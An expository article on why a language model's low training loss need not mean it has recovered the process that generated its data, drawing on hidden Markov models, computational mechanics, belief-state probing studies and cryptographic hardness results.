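# Low training loss without recovery of the true generative mechanism

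## What does a low loss measure, and what would recovering the mechanism mean?

A predictive model uses what has come so far to assign probabilities to what comes next. Its loss is the average penalty for its prediction errors, and training adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to lower that loss. The data came from some generative process, perhaps a planet moving under gravity or a program drawing random numbers. The mechanism of that process is the set of variables and steps that produce its output. A trained neural network also has a mechanism, but standard training compares only the model's probabilities with the observed outcomes, not the two mechanisms. A model can therefore reach the lowest possible loss while computing something different from what the process computed.

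Engineers who fit equations to physical systems have long asked whether two different systems could generate the same observations. *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?* (Yuan and Liu, 2026) traces this question to work by Bellman and Åström in 1970. Large language models have made the question more pressing, because they learn by predicting text and people then rely on them well outside the text they learned from. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that AI developers should compare their models by this loss and let it inform shared safety standards, so it matters exactly what the loss measures.

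### Cross-entropy and its floor

The usual loss for such models is cross-entropy. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model receives the first three words, and its loss on the fourth is minus the logarithm of the probability it assigned to "chocolate". Cross-entropy is the average of this loss over every token (a word or piece of a word) in the text. Base-2 logarithms give the loss in bits, so a probability of 1/2 for the actual word gives a loss of 1 bit, and a probability of 1/8 gives 3 bits. Natural logarithms give the loss in nats, each about 1.44 bits.

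Let p(y|x) be the true probability that symbol y follows context x, and q(y|x) the probability the model gives it. For any symbol,

−log q(y|x) = −log p(y|x) + log [p(y|x) / q(y|x)].

Averaging both sides over the contexts and symbols that the process produces gives

cross-entropy = H(Y|X) + average over contexts of KL(p‖q).

H(Y|X) is the entropy of the data given the context, which is the average loss of a predictor that knows the true probabilities. No model can have a lower average loss, so *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) equates this entropy with the loss of the best possible predictor. KL(p‖q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution p to the model's distribution q, is the sum of p log(p/q) over next symbols. It is never negative, and its average over contexts is the excess loss, which is zero only when the two distributions agree in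 every context that occurs.

Only the excess loss, which is the loss minus the entropy of the source, measures how good a model is. A predictor that gives heads a probability of one half on every flip has a loss of 1 bit per flip for any coin. For a fair coin, that is the lowest achievable expected loss. But a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of 0.47 bits per flip, so more than half of the predictor's loss is avoidable.

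Nobody knows the floor for real text. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) uses an estimate of 0.317 nats per byte, with a range from 0.260 to 0.334. A model with a loss of 0.40 would then have an excess between 0.07 and 0.14. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) notes that one cannot tell from the penalty on a given word how much of it is entropy and how much is excess.

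On a fixed test set, however, the floor doesn't change, so any fall in the loss is a fall in the excess, which makes the loss a useful gauge of progress. Raschka finds it striking how well OpenAI's figures, measured on held-out code, still track perceived performance in real use. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool but points out that pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. Comparing developers is harder because, as Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, different data sets and different ways of splitting text into tokens give different scores.

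For a calibrated model, one whose 70% predictions come true 70% of the time, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues show that the excess loss equals the information about the next symbol that the context contains but the model's prediction leaves out. A model that always predicts the overall symbol frequencies is calibrated, but it has excess loss because it ignores the context. Hidden variables affect the excess loss only to the extent that they make the next symbol more predictable from the context.

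### A machine with two hidden bits

A very small machine can show this. At each step it draws two hidden fair bits, A and B, independent of each other and of everything else. It then prints their exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they agree. The pairs 00, 01, 10 and 11 are equally likely and two of the four print a 1, so each printed symbol is a fair coin flip, independent of the symbols before it, with an entropy of 1 bit.

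A predictor that always answers one half has a loss of −log₂(1/2) = 1 bit and an excess loss of zero. No predictor that uses only the printed record can achieve a lower expected loss, even if it was built with full knowledge of the machine. Yet this predictor contains no information about A or B, or even that there are two of them. A single fair coin would produce the same distribution of outputs, as would a machine that draws three bits and prints the XOR of all three, or one that draws two and discards the second. Collecting more output therefore cannot distinguish these machines.

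The conclusion changes if the machine prints A, then B, then their XOR, and repeats. A predictor that knows where each round begins can work out every third symbol from the two before it, so the entropy falls to 2/3 of a bit per symbol. Always assigning probability one half still gives a loss of 1 bit per symbol, which is 1/3 of a bit above the entropy. To remove that excess, a model has to combine the two bits somehow. Minimizing loss therefore does encourage a model to capture structure, but only structure that improves its predictions.

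### The models, and a tool for looking inside them

The XOR machine is a trivial case of a hidden Markov model. Such a model has an unseen state that changes at random and emits visible symbols, and the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one. In the XOR machine, the state is the pair (A, B), redrawn at each step. Hidden Markov models are convenient for experiments because a researcher who writes one down knows the true mechanism and can calculate the best possible predictions.

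A recurrent network reads a sequence one symbol at a time. It keeps a list of numbers, called its hidden state, and at each step uses the same learned function to compute the next state from the current state and the new symbol. It makes predictions from the hidden state alone, so it broadly resembles a state machine.

The transformer, the architecture behind most large language models, instead processes all positions of a sequence in parallel through a fixed stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention gives each position a weighted mixture of information from the sequence, with weights that depend on the content, and a small network then transforms the result at each position. In a language model, a position receives information only from itself and earlier positions. The number of layers limits how many operations can run one after another in a single pass, however long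 the input. This still allows shortcuts that compute an automaton's states in far fewer sequential steps than the input has symbols.

To find out what such a network contains, researchers often use the linear probe, which *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced. They record the network's activations h at some layer and fit a function ŷ = g(Wh + b) to predict a chosen property from h. They train only W and b, leaving the network unchanged, and g converts the result into, say, a probability. If the probe does well on held-out inputs, a linear function can read the property from the activations. The network may not use that property, however, because activations can carry leftover information that no later layer accesses, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, warns.

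A probe's success can also reflect the input more than the network's computation. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, therefore ask whether an equally simple function could read the property directly from the raw input. Suppose a network has just read two bits, A and B. A linear probe that finds A shows very little about the network, because A was already in the input. Finding the XOR of A and B shows more, because no linear classifier can compute XOR from the two raw bits, so the network must have done some of the computation.

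### Five things that "recovery" can mean

The claim that a model has recovered the process behind its data can mean at least five things. The fair coin, as a model of the original XOR machine, recovers it in some of these senses but not others.

| What must match | What that requires | Does the coin match? |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution of outputs | The model gives every sequence its true probability | Yes |
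| Grouping of histories into states | The model treats two pasts alike exactly when they have the same prospects | Yes: all pasts are equivalent |
| Hidden variables, up to relabelling | The model has counterparts of the unseen quantities | No |
| Steps of computation | The model reaches its output by the same operations | No |
| Response to interventions | The model changes as the process does when someone sets a variable by hand | No |

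Here, a state is a summary of the past that is sufficient for predicting the future. The survey *World Models* (2026) applies the same requirement to the latent state in a world model, which is a model's internal account of its environment and how it changes. In the machine that prints all three symbols, the openings 01 and 10 belong to one state because a 1 is certain to follow either. The openings 00 and 11 belong to another. A model could predict every symbol correctly while storing 01 and 10 as two unrelated codes.

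Recovering the **hidden variables** is a stronger demand. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) formalises it as approximately inverting the generative process to get the latent variables back from the observed data. Some ambiguity is harmless, because the XOR machine stays the same if we exchange the names A and B, or swap 0 and 1 in both bits at once. But when the machine prints a 1, the hidden bits are equally likely to be 01 or 10, and no relabelling can tell us which. Statisticians would say the hidden bits are not identifiable, meaning that the distribution of the data does not determine them.

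**Computation.** A model can have the right inputs and outputs but compute the outputs differently from the process. For example, a program can compute XOR by adding the bits and taking the remainder after division by two, or by looking up one of four stored answers. Li and colleagues describe a larger example, a program that predicts every tic-tac-toe board from a table of move sequences. The program never makes a mistake, but they see little use in saying that it has a model of the game. On their definition, a network contains a world model only if some simple function maps its activations to a simplified description of the world, so perfect accuracy alone is not enough.

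**Interventions.** Yuan and Liu give the clearest example. An object circles a fixed centre at radius 1 and speed 1. Under one candidate law, the pull towards the centre weakens with the square of the distance, like gravity. Under the other, it grows in proportion to the distance, like the pull of a spring. In units where both pulls equal 1 at radius 1, the two laws give the same circle with the same timing. Telling two equally likely laws apart takes one bit of information, and even an endless, noiseless recording of this orbit supplies none of it. If the object is instead released from rest at radius 2, its inward acceleration is 1/4 under the first law and 2 under the second, and after 0.4 units of time the two radii differ by about 0.14. Even with noisy instruments, repeating this release separates the laws.

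Whether an intervention can distinguish the XOR machine from a coin depends on which inputs it fixes. If A is held at 0, the machine prints B, which is still a fair coin flip. If A is held at 0 and B at 1, the machine prints 1 every time, which a fair coin would not do. Even two programs that match under all these interventions may compute their outputs differently. The adding program and the lookup program respond identically to every setting of A and B, and only interfering with their intermediate steps could tell them apart.

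### Why this is not overfitting

An overfitted model has learned accidental features of its training examples, so it does badly on new examples drawn in the same way. The standard check, a test set held back from training, detects this. The models discussed here pass that check. For example, the always-one-half predictor has a loss of 1 bit per symbol on new output from the XOR machine, the same as on the old output.

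In a toy experiment in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a three-layer network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training set, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with this arrangement but no better than chance once the shapes moved, because it had learned their position instead of their shape. Such a rule is a statistical shortcut. It relies on a regularity in the training distribution, so unlike an overfitted rule, it works on the ordinary test set and fails only on out-of-distribution pictures that lack the regularity.

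The same gap appears in language modelling. *Position* (Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues, 2024) describes a transformer trained on strings of a's followed by the same number of b's. These strings follow two rules: the letters occur equally often, and no a comes after a b. When given openings that break the ordering rule, such as abaa, the model still finished with equal numbers of a's and b's in 43.7% of cases, averaged over 20 training runs. Two further models, one trained with an extra signal that encouraged this behaviour and one with a signal that discouraged it, reached the same minimal test loss but behaved very differently on the same openings.

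The loss could not have distinguished the three models. An opening like abaa has probability zero in the data, and the KL term averages only over contexts that occur, so a model's predictions after abaa do not affect the loss. A larger test set from the same source would contain no such openings either. Reizinger and colleagues attribute the 43.7% to inductive bias, a learner's tendency towards certain kinds of function when the data are consistent with several.

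## What must a perfect predictor represent?

A predictor with zero excess loss can give any answer at all after an opening that never occurs, like abaa in the language of a's and b's. After every opening that does occur, its probabilities must be right, and this requirement reaches well beyond the next symbol. By the chain rule of probability, the chance that a history h continues with the symbols x₁x₂x₃ is

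P(x₁x₂x₃ | h) = P(x₁ | h) · P(x₂ | hx₁) · P(x₃ | hx₁x₂).

Every factor on the right is a next-symbol probability, and the same formula holds for futures of any length. A model with the correct next-symbol probabilities therefore assigns every longer future its true probability, even if training scored it only on the next symbol.

### Histories with the same future

Two histories are equivalent if every possible future has the same probability after one as after the other. Suppose a machine prints A, then B, then their XOR. Whether a round opens with 0 or 1, the next symbol is a fair coin flip. But the next two symbols are 00 or 11 after a 0, and 01 or 10 after a 1, so the two openings are not equivalent. For someone who knows where each round begins, the machine has five classes of history: one for the start of a round, one for each value of A, and one for each value of the upcoming XOR.

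The same idea appears in the theory of formal languages, where a language is a set of permitted strings. In the Myhill–Nerode theorem of 1957, two strings are equivalent if exactly the same endings turn them into permitted strings. A finite automaton can recognise the language if and only if there are finitely many equivalence classes, and the smallest deterministic automaton has one state per class. For example, two states are enough to recognise strings with an even number of 1s. Researchers have since used this relation to test models of routes and board games.

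Computational mechanics, developed by Crutchfield, Young and Shalizi, extends the idea to random processes and calls the classes causal states. *Computational Mechanics* (Shalizi and Crutchfield, 2001) proves that the causal states predict as well as the entire past, and that any other states that predict equally well can only subdivide them. The smallest such set is therefore unique, except for how it treats histories of probability zero.

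The size of a set of states can be measured by its entropy. At a randomly chosen moment, the five causal states of the XOR machine have an entropy of 2.25 bits. A predictor that stores 00, 11, 01 and 10 as four separate codes needs 2.58 bits, and its loss is no lower.

A process's causal states and the transitions between them make up its ε-machine, which *The Origins of Computational Mechanics* (2017) describes as the "effective theory" of the process. "Causal" is used here in a limited sense that Shalizi and Crutchfield call purely phenomenological. For example, the machine that prints only the XOR has one causal state, however many hidden bits it draws.

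### Why a recurrent network must keep histories apart

Let r(h) be the hidden state of a recurrent network after history h. This state alone determines the network's prediction and, together with the next symbol x, the next state r(hx). Suppose two histories h and h′ lead to the same hidden state. The network then makes the same prediction after both. If the same symbol x follows each, the states r(hx) and r(h′x) also coincide, so the predictions keep matching through any shared continuation. With zero excess loss, all these predictions are correct, so by the chain rule every future has the same probability after h as after h′, which makes the two histories equivalent.

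A perfect recurrent predictor must therefore be in different hidden states after inequivalent histories. In the XOR machine, the network must store A while it predicts B, although A is irrelevant to that prediction. The proof does not establish how the network stores A, and equivalent histories may also lead to different hidden states. The result requires the excess loss to be exactly zero, because a network can merge some inequivalent histories with only a small increase in loss.

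For a transformer, the argument fails at the step from r(h) to r(hx), because attention lets each new position read the earlier ones again. The activation that produces the prediction for B need not contain A, because once B has arrived, attention can retrieve A from the position where it first appeared. The activations at all positions together must distinguish inequivalent histories, but they do so trivially because they include the input symbols. So even a perfect loss does not require any single activation of a transformer to hold the predictive state.

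### Updating a belief

For data from a hidden Markov model, a perfect observer can summarise the past in a belief state, the probabilities it assigns to the hidden states. For example, a machine might have two hidden states, L and R. It prints a 1 with probability 0.75 in state L and 0.25 in state R. After each symbol it switches state with probability 0.2.

Before seeing anything, the observer gives each state a probability of 0.5. If the machine prints a 1, Bayes' rule raises the probability that it was in L to 0.75. The machine may then have switched, so the probability that it is now in L is

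0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.65,

and the probability that the next symbol is a 1 is 0.65 × 0.75 + 0.35 × 0.25 = 0.575. A second 1 raises the belief in L to 0.709 and the prediction to 0.604. A 0 in its place would have lowered the belief to 0.429.

In general, let η be the belief written as a row of probabilities, and let T⁽ˣ⁾ be the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that the machine prints x and moves from state i to state j. The new belief is

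η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**),

where **1** is a column of ones and the denominator is the probability of x. For this machine, T⁽¹⁾ has the rows (0.60, 0.15) and (0.05, 0.20), and applying it to (0.5, 0.5) gives (0.65, 0.35) again.

Each further 1 in a run raises the belief by a smaller step, so this two-state machine has infinitely many belief states. Each gives a different prediction, so the process also has infinitely many causal states. Perfect prediction therefore requires storing a real number, even though one bit of memory is enough to generate the stream. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) points out that beliefs also have a useful geometry, because nearby beliefs lead to similar predictions about the future.

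### Different machines, one process

Now consider a second machine, with hidden states L′ and R′. It prints a 1 with probability 0.7 in L′ and 0.3 in R′. Its chance of switching depends on what it has just printed: 17/112, or about 15%, after the symbol that its state favours, and 5/16, or about 31%, after the other. From an even start, a 1 raises the belief in L′ to 0.6875, and the probability of another 1 is 0.6875 × 0.7 + 0.3125 × 0.3 = 0.575. After a second 1 it is 0.604. These are the first machine's predictions, and the agreement continues forever, because after every history

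belief in L = 0.1 + 0.8 × belief in L′.

*On the Computational Complexity of Hidden Markov Model Identification* (2026) notes that researchers commonly disregard rivals that only rename the hidden states. These two machines have different printing probabilities and different switching rules, so they differ by more than names. *Synchronization and Control in Intrinsic and Designed Computation* (Crutchfield, Ellison and colleagues, 2010) calls such alternatives presentations of a process. Some presentations are smaller than the process's ε-machine, including both of these two-state machines, because the ε-machine of their shared process has infinitely many states.

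The linear relation between the two beliefs reflects a general result. *Local Equivalence Problem in Hidden Markov Model* (2018) proves that two hidden Markov models give the same outputs exactly when an invertible linear map connects their reduced forms, which leave out whatever has no effect on the output. The result is easiest to state for generalized hidden Markov models. Like ordinary hidden Markov models, these have an initial vector η₀ and one matrix per symbol, and they assign a sequence w the probability η₀T⁽ʷ⁾**1**, where T⁽ʷ⁾ is the product of the matrices for its symbols. But the entries of the vector and matrices may be negative, as long as no sequence receives a negative probability.

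The smallest model of this kind that generates a given process is unique up to a change of basis, which replaces every T⁽ˣ⁾ by ST⁽ˣ⁾S⁻¹ for one invertible matrix S and adjusts the vectors to match. Riechers and Elliott (2025), in *Identifiability and minimality bounds of quantum and post-quantum models*, use this fact to decide whether any two models generate the same process. Two models with at most n dimensions are equivalent if they assign the same probability to every sequence of 2n − 1 symbols, so for the two machines above it is enough to compare the eight sequences of length three.

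Prior assumptions can narrow the choice. If we know that the machine has two states and that its switching does not depend on the printed symbol, only the first machine remains, apart from swapping the names L and R. *Finite state space non parametric Hidden Markov Models are in general identifiable* (2013) proves a broader uniqueness result, in which the distribution of three consecutive observations is enough to identify the model. Uniqueness can still fail when two hidden states have the same output distribution, and *Learning Parametric-Output HMMs with Two Aliased States* (2015) determines which equally small machines then produce the same process.

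### Belief states in trained transformers

The Mess3 process has three hidden states and three symbols. A belief about its hidden state is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty, and the beliefs that histories can produce form a fractal in this triangle. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) ran the first of the belief-geometry experiments. They trained a transformer on Mess3 and fitted a linear map from its 64 final-layer activations to the true beliefs. The mapped activations reproduced the fractal.

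The pattern emerged gradually during training. It also appeared when the researchers fitted the map on 20% of the inputs and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the best map sent every point to the centre of the triangle.

Mess3 has a weakness as a test, because its next-symbol probabilities already determine the belief. The study's second process, the XOR machine that prints all three bits, avoids this problem. An observer who does not know where a round begins can be in any of 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-symbol probabilities.

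The activations of all the transformer's layers together represented these beliefs well, though no single layer did. Distances between the represented beliefs matched the true distances with an R² of 0.95, where 1 would be a perfect linear fit. They matched the distances between next-symbol probabilities with an R² of only 0.31. The transformer had therefore kept distinctions that were unnecessary for predicting the next symbol.

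No theorem required the transformer to represent beliefs linearly. Shai and colleagues acknowledge that what optimal prediction implies is much less obvious for transformers than for recurrent networks. They also cite a transformer with weights chosen by hand by Rick Goldstein, which solves the XOR task perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. The finding of linear beliefs therefore shows what training tends to produce. Even when a transformer does represent beliefs, it need not compute them with the step-by-step formula. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, find that attention performs Bayesian updating in parallel and only partially.

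### "Quantum" and "post-quantum" processes

Mess3 has a small, ordinary hidden Markov model that a network can match. *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (Riechers, Elliott and Shai, 2025) examines what happens when a process has no finite model of this kind.

An ordinary hidden Markov model has a finite list of hidden states, and a belief is a mixture of them. A qubit, the simplest quantum memory, has a continuum of definite states that can be pictured as the surface of a sphere, and beliefs about it fill the ball inside. Repeatedly measuring one qubit can generate some streams of symbols that no hidden Markov model with finitely many states generates exactly. Post-quantum models come from hypothetical theories more general than quantum mechanics, in which beliefs can fill other convex shapes. Generalized hidden Markov models cover all three cases.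 "Quantum" and "post-quantum" here describe the smallest model of the data; the data are plain symbols, and the networks are ordinary software.

The study's three main processes are as follows:

- **Mess3** stays in its current hidden state 90% of the time and moves to each of the other two 5% of the time. It then prints the new state's own letter with probability 0.85.
- **Bloch Walk** has four symbols. The belief is a point in a disc, a slice through the qubit's ball, and each symbol pushes the point in one of four directions. The effect on predictions is slight. All four symbols start with probability 25%. After a 0, another 0 has a probability of 26.9% and a 1 has 23.1%, while the other two stay at 25%.
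- **Moon** has the symbols a, b and c. Its matrices imply that, once an a has appeared, the belief depends on a single running score. Each a resets the score to zero, each b adds 1 and each c subtracts about 0.69. A short computer program could keep this score, but no finite set of hidden states and no finite-dimensional quantum memory generates the process exactly.

The researchers trained transformers and LSTMs (recurrent networks with learned gates that control their memory) to predict the next symbol in eight-symbol sequences. Each network had four layers of 64 units. The researchers combined the activations of all layers for every sequence that the process could produce within this window, then fitted a single affine map (a linear map plus a constant) from these activations to the beliefs of the smallest model.

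For comparison, they ran the same fit on networks with random, untrained weights. They also tried to map the trained networks' activations to the beliefs of a Markov-order-3 approximation, which predicts from only the last three symbols. For Bloch Walk, this approximation has 64 states, which is also the number of units in each layer.

The smallest model fitted best in every case, and the random networks fitted poorly. For Bloch Walk, the error of the fit fell by more than 80% within the first 20 to 40 passes of training, while the order-3 fit stayed poor throughout. The researchers also compared the angles between pairs of beliefs in the theory with the angles between the same pairs as decoded from the networks:

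| Process | Smallest exact generator | R² for smallest model | R² for order-3 approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mess3 | Three-state hidden Markov model | 0.99–1.00 | 0.50–0.88 |
| Bloch Walk | One qubit | 0.99–1.00 | 0.42–0.56 |
| Moon | Three-dimensional generalized model | 0.99–1.00 | 0.36 |

The close agreement between such different architectures is good evidence that the geometry comes from the data. The comparison with the order-3 model is less decisive because it provides evidence against only one finite alternative. On sequences of eight symbols, a large enough ordinary hidden Markov model could reproduce any of these processes exactly.

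In all three processes, the belief is a linear function of the next-symbol probabilities. In Bloch Walk, for example, the difference between the probabilities of 0 and 1 gives one coordinate of the point in the disc. These fits therefore cannot show whether a network represents more than its next prediction.

A fourth process, FRDN, is more informative on this point. It has only two symbols, so a single number specifies the next-symbol distribution, whereas the belief has three coordinates. Riechers and colleagues report that transformers, LSTMs and two other kinds of recurrent network all represented its smallest model well. The task is still simple, because each *a* resets the belief, which then depends only on how many *b*'s have followed.

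### Larger models, and what they recover

These networks were tiny, and the 2024 study did not test whether the transformer used the belief states researchers found in it. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) addressed both limitations in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*. They gave six open language models, none trained for the task, sequences of 20,000 symbols from 40 hidden Markov models. Linear probes recovered the belief states with peak R² values between 0.83 and 0.99.

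The researchers then altered the activations at the last ten positions to encode a different belief. The models' predictions moved towards those implied by the new belief, but inserting a random belief had no such effect. In two of the four families of process, and in some versions of a third, the activations contained more information about the belief than the next-symbol probabilities could explain. It remains unresolved whether this extra information affects predictions beyond the next symbol. The probe scores also call for some caution, because activations from sequences with only short-range structure scored surprisingly high for most of the processes.

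The networks in these experiments have recovered the predictive state to a good approximation, but neither probes nor interventions of this kind can determine which machine produced the stream. The belief in L is always 0.1 plus 0.8 times the belief in L′, so a linear probe that reads one can read the other equally well with different weights. Likewise, changing the activations to encode a belief about L is the same intervention as changing them to encode the corresponding belief about L′. A laboratory measuring a qubit and a laptop calculating the Bloch Walk probabilities could produce streams with the same distribution, and a network trained on either stream would have no information about which of them produced it.

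## Can a model predict well on average without finding the process?

A perfect recurrent predictor must distinguish inequivalent histories, but the proof requires an excess loss of exactly zero, and trained models always have some excess loss. For many processes, a model can ignore everything that happened more than a few dozen steps ago and still have a small excess loss.

### Short memory, small average error

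*Prediction with a Short Memory* (Sharan, Kakade and colleagues, 2016) compares two predictors. One uses the true process and the entire past. The other is a Markov model of order L, which uses only the probability of each symbol given the L symbols before it. The Markov model's average loss exceeds the first predictor's by at most I/L, where I is the mutual information between past and future, the number of bits that knowing the past saves in describing the future.

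Intuitively, if a full-memory predictor would have predicted some symbol much better than the short-window model did, that symbol carries information about the distant past. Once the symbol has appeared, it is inside the window and helps with the next predictions. The past holds only I bits of information about the future, so the model can make only a limited number of such bad predictions.

The proof is short for a process whose statistics stay the same over time. Let e_j be the average excess loss of the best predictor that uses only the last j symbols. Suppose an observer who knows nothing of the past reads L symbols in a row, predicting the first with no context, the second with one symbol of context, and so on. By the chain rule for mutual information, the excess losses add up to what these L symbols reveal about the past, which is at most I:

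e₀ + e₁ + … + e_(L−1) ≤ I.

Extra context never makes the best predictor worse on average, so e_L is no larger than any of the L terms on the left. Therefore L × e_L ≤ I, which gives the bound.

In a hidden Markov model, the past affects the future only through the current hidden state, so I is at most the base-2 logarithm of the number of states. With 1,024 states, past and future share at most 10 bits, and a window of 100 symbols gives an excess of at most 0.1 bit per symbol. In the two-state machine with states L and R, they share at most 1 bit, so a window of ten symbols gives the same bound on the excess. Yet predicting that machine perfectly requires infinitely many belief states. Sharan and colleagues note that, in general, the memory needed to store everything relevant about the past can be exponentially larger than I.

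The bound does not depend on how far back the dependencies reach. The study illustrates this with a machine that cycles through n hidden states and prints the same binary sequence of length n forever. Suppose n is 1,024 and the sequence comes from coin flips. The last ten symbols then match the correct position in the cycle and, on average, about one wrong position, while the last 20 almost always match only the correct one. A predictor can therefore look up the next symbol from the previous 20, without tracking its position or using the cycle's length.

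In that example, the short window barely increases the loss. Sharan and colleagues use a different machine to show that the bound is nearly tight. It outputs random bits and later repeats the first few. Say each round has 90 random bits followed by a copy of the first ten, and the predictor is given its position in the round. The entropy is 0.9 bits per symbol. A window of 89 symbols is too short to include the bit being copied, so the predictor can only guess, and its loss is 1 bit per symbol. Past and future share 9 bits of information on average, so the bound on the excess loss is 9/89, or 0.101 bits per symbol, and the actual excess is 0.1. The predictor has missed the only rule in the process. If 990 random bits came before the copy, missing the rule would raise the loss by only 0.01 bits per symbol.

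Sharan and colleagues consider average error a sensible measure for financial forecasting, where a Markov model of high enough order would suffice. But for language, they read their theorem as a kind of negative result, because no short passage conveys the main message of a story. They suggest scoring models only at chosen points, as a question-answering test does, or giving more weight to less common words. However, they suspect that their proof would extend to some of these reweighted scores.

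### What the short window costs

A short-memory predictor needs a row in its table for every possible window. For binary windows of 100 symbols, that is 2¹⁰⁰ rows, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. The repeating machine is an exception, because only 1,024 different windows ever occur. A hidden Markov model with 1,024 states has only about a million transition probabilities. With unlimited computing power, a learner could predict it well from an amount of data roughly proportional to the number of parameters. A learner that could find the process efficiently would therefore need far less data than a short-memory predictor.

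Sharan and colleagues prove that, for some families of hidden Markov models, no efficient learner can do much better than the table. The proofs assume that certain well-studied problems, such as learning parity with noise, are hard. In one example of that problem, a machine prints 100 random bits and then the XOR of a fixed, hidden subset of them, with the XOR bit flipped 4% of the time. Finding the subset from examples is thought to be hard. The fastest algorithm the study cites needs about 2^(n/log n) steps and examples for n-bit inputs.

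A predictor can achieve nearly the best possible average loss without solving this problem. If it always assigns probability one half to the XOR bit, its loss on that bit is 1 bit, while the best possible loss is 0.24 bits. Averaged over all 101 symbols, the excess is only 0.0075 bits. To increase this excess, the construction outputs many XORs of the same random bits, each over a different subset. With 50 of them, always predicting one half adds 0.25 bits per symbol to the loss. In general, reaching an average error of ε on a random n-state machine from this family takes at least as much time or data as learning parity with noise on inputs of about (log n)/ε bits.

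For large alphabets, the proof uses constraint problems instead. Each letter stands for a true-or-false variable or its negation, and the machine has a hidden assignment of truth values. It prints k random letters and then several XORs of their truth values, with occasional noise. A learner that predicted the XORs well could distinguish these lists of constraints from purely random ones, in which no assignment satisfies nearly all the constraints. Sharan and colleagues adopt a conjecture that no polynomial-time algorithm can do this without a very large number of constraints. Under that conjecture, an efficient learner needs on the order of d^(c log n/ε) observations, where d is the alphabet size and c is a constant. The table needs a number of the same form.

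Small processes are much easier to predict. Han, Jiang and Wu (2024), in *Prediction from compression for models with infinite memory*, give a polynomial-time prediction method for hidden Markov models with a fixed number of states and symbols. After n symbols, its excess loss is of order (log n)/n, which they prove is the best possible rate. The earlier guarantee, from Markov approximation, was of order 1/log n. For a million symbols, ignoring constants, these rates are about 0.00001 and 0.07.

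The method works even when the data do not determine the model's parameters. Han and colleagues give the example of a chain that moves at a "glacial speed". It is easy to predict because its next state is almost certainly its current one, but it changes state too rarely for anyone to estimate the transition probabilities. Their guarantee also has limits. They prove, under cryptographic assumptions, that efficient predictors do much worse once the number of states or symbols grows with the length of the data.

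### Simple rules that efficient predictors cannot use

Pseudorandom data present the opposite difficulty, because a short program produces them but the loss stays high. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a much longer string that no polynomial-time test can distinguish from coin flips with more than a negligible advantage. Yao's 1982 theorem shows that this is equivalent to unpredictability, meaning that no polynomial-time predictor can guess the next bit noticeably better than chance. Nobody has proved that such generators exist, but modern cryptography depends on them. JAX, a widely used machine-learning library, generates random numbers by encrypting 1, 2, 3 and so on with the seed as the key.

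Suppose a pseudorandom generator turns a 256-bit seed into a million bits. The seed is the only source of chance, so the entropy of the output is at most 256 bits, or less than 0.0003 bits per symbol. But an efficient predictor has a loss of almost exactly 1 bit per symbol, nearly all of it in excess of the entropy. Fair coin flips give the same loss, so an observer cannot tell from the loss alone whether the data contain a simple rule.

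*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) divides the information in data into structure that an observer with limited computing time can learn and a part that remains random to that observer. The structural part, called epiplexity, is the length of the program that minimizes the sum of program length and expected loss when predicting the data within the time limit. The paper proves that n bits of pseudorandom output have almost n bits of randomness and close to constant epiplexity. A model trained on such data therefore has essentially nothing to learn.

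Limited computing time can also lead a model to learn structure that the process never used. Finzi and colleagues discuss Conway's Game of Life, in which a simple rule updates every cell of a grid. An observer with unlimited computing power can run the rule. An observer with less can predict better by learning the patterns that emerge, such as "gliders" that travel across the grid, and how they interact. The program that generated the data doesn't contain these patterns.

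Even complete knowledge of a process may not make prediction feasible. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) considers texts that state a large number and then its prime factors. A program can easily write such texts by choosing the primes first and multiplying them. A next-token predictor receives the product first, so it must factor the number even if it has recovered the program exactly. Factoring is believed to be infeasible when the number is the product of two large random primes.

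### What hardness results say about one data set

*Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata* (Kearns and Valiant, 1994) uses cryptography to show that learning finite automata can be hard. The paper treats an eavesdropper as a learning algorithm. In public-key cryptography, anyone can encrypt a message, so an eavesdropper can produce unlimited pairs of encrypted and original messages. Each pair is a training example for the decryption function. That function has a short description, because the owner of the secret key can compute it easily. If eavesdroppers could learn it efficiently from examples, they could decrypt messages without the key.

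To turn this into a result about automata, Kearns and Valiant look for the simplest machines that can still decrypt. They supply extra powers of the encrypted number with each example, which makes decryption easier for someone with the key without weakening the code. They then prove that an efficient learner for automata of moderate size could be used to invert RSA encryption and factor a class of large numbers. This holds even if the learner does only slightly better than guessing and each automaton accepts strings of only one length. The learner may express its answer in any efficiently computable form, so using a neural network doesn't avoid the problem.

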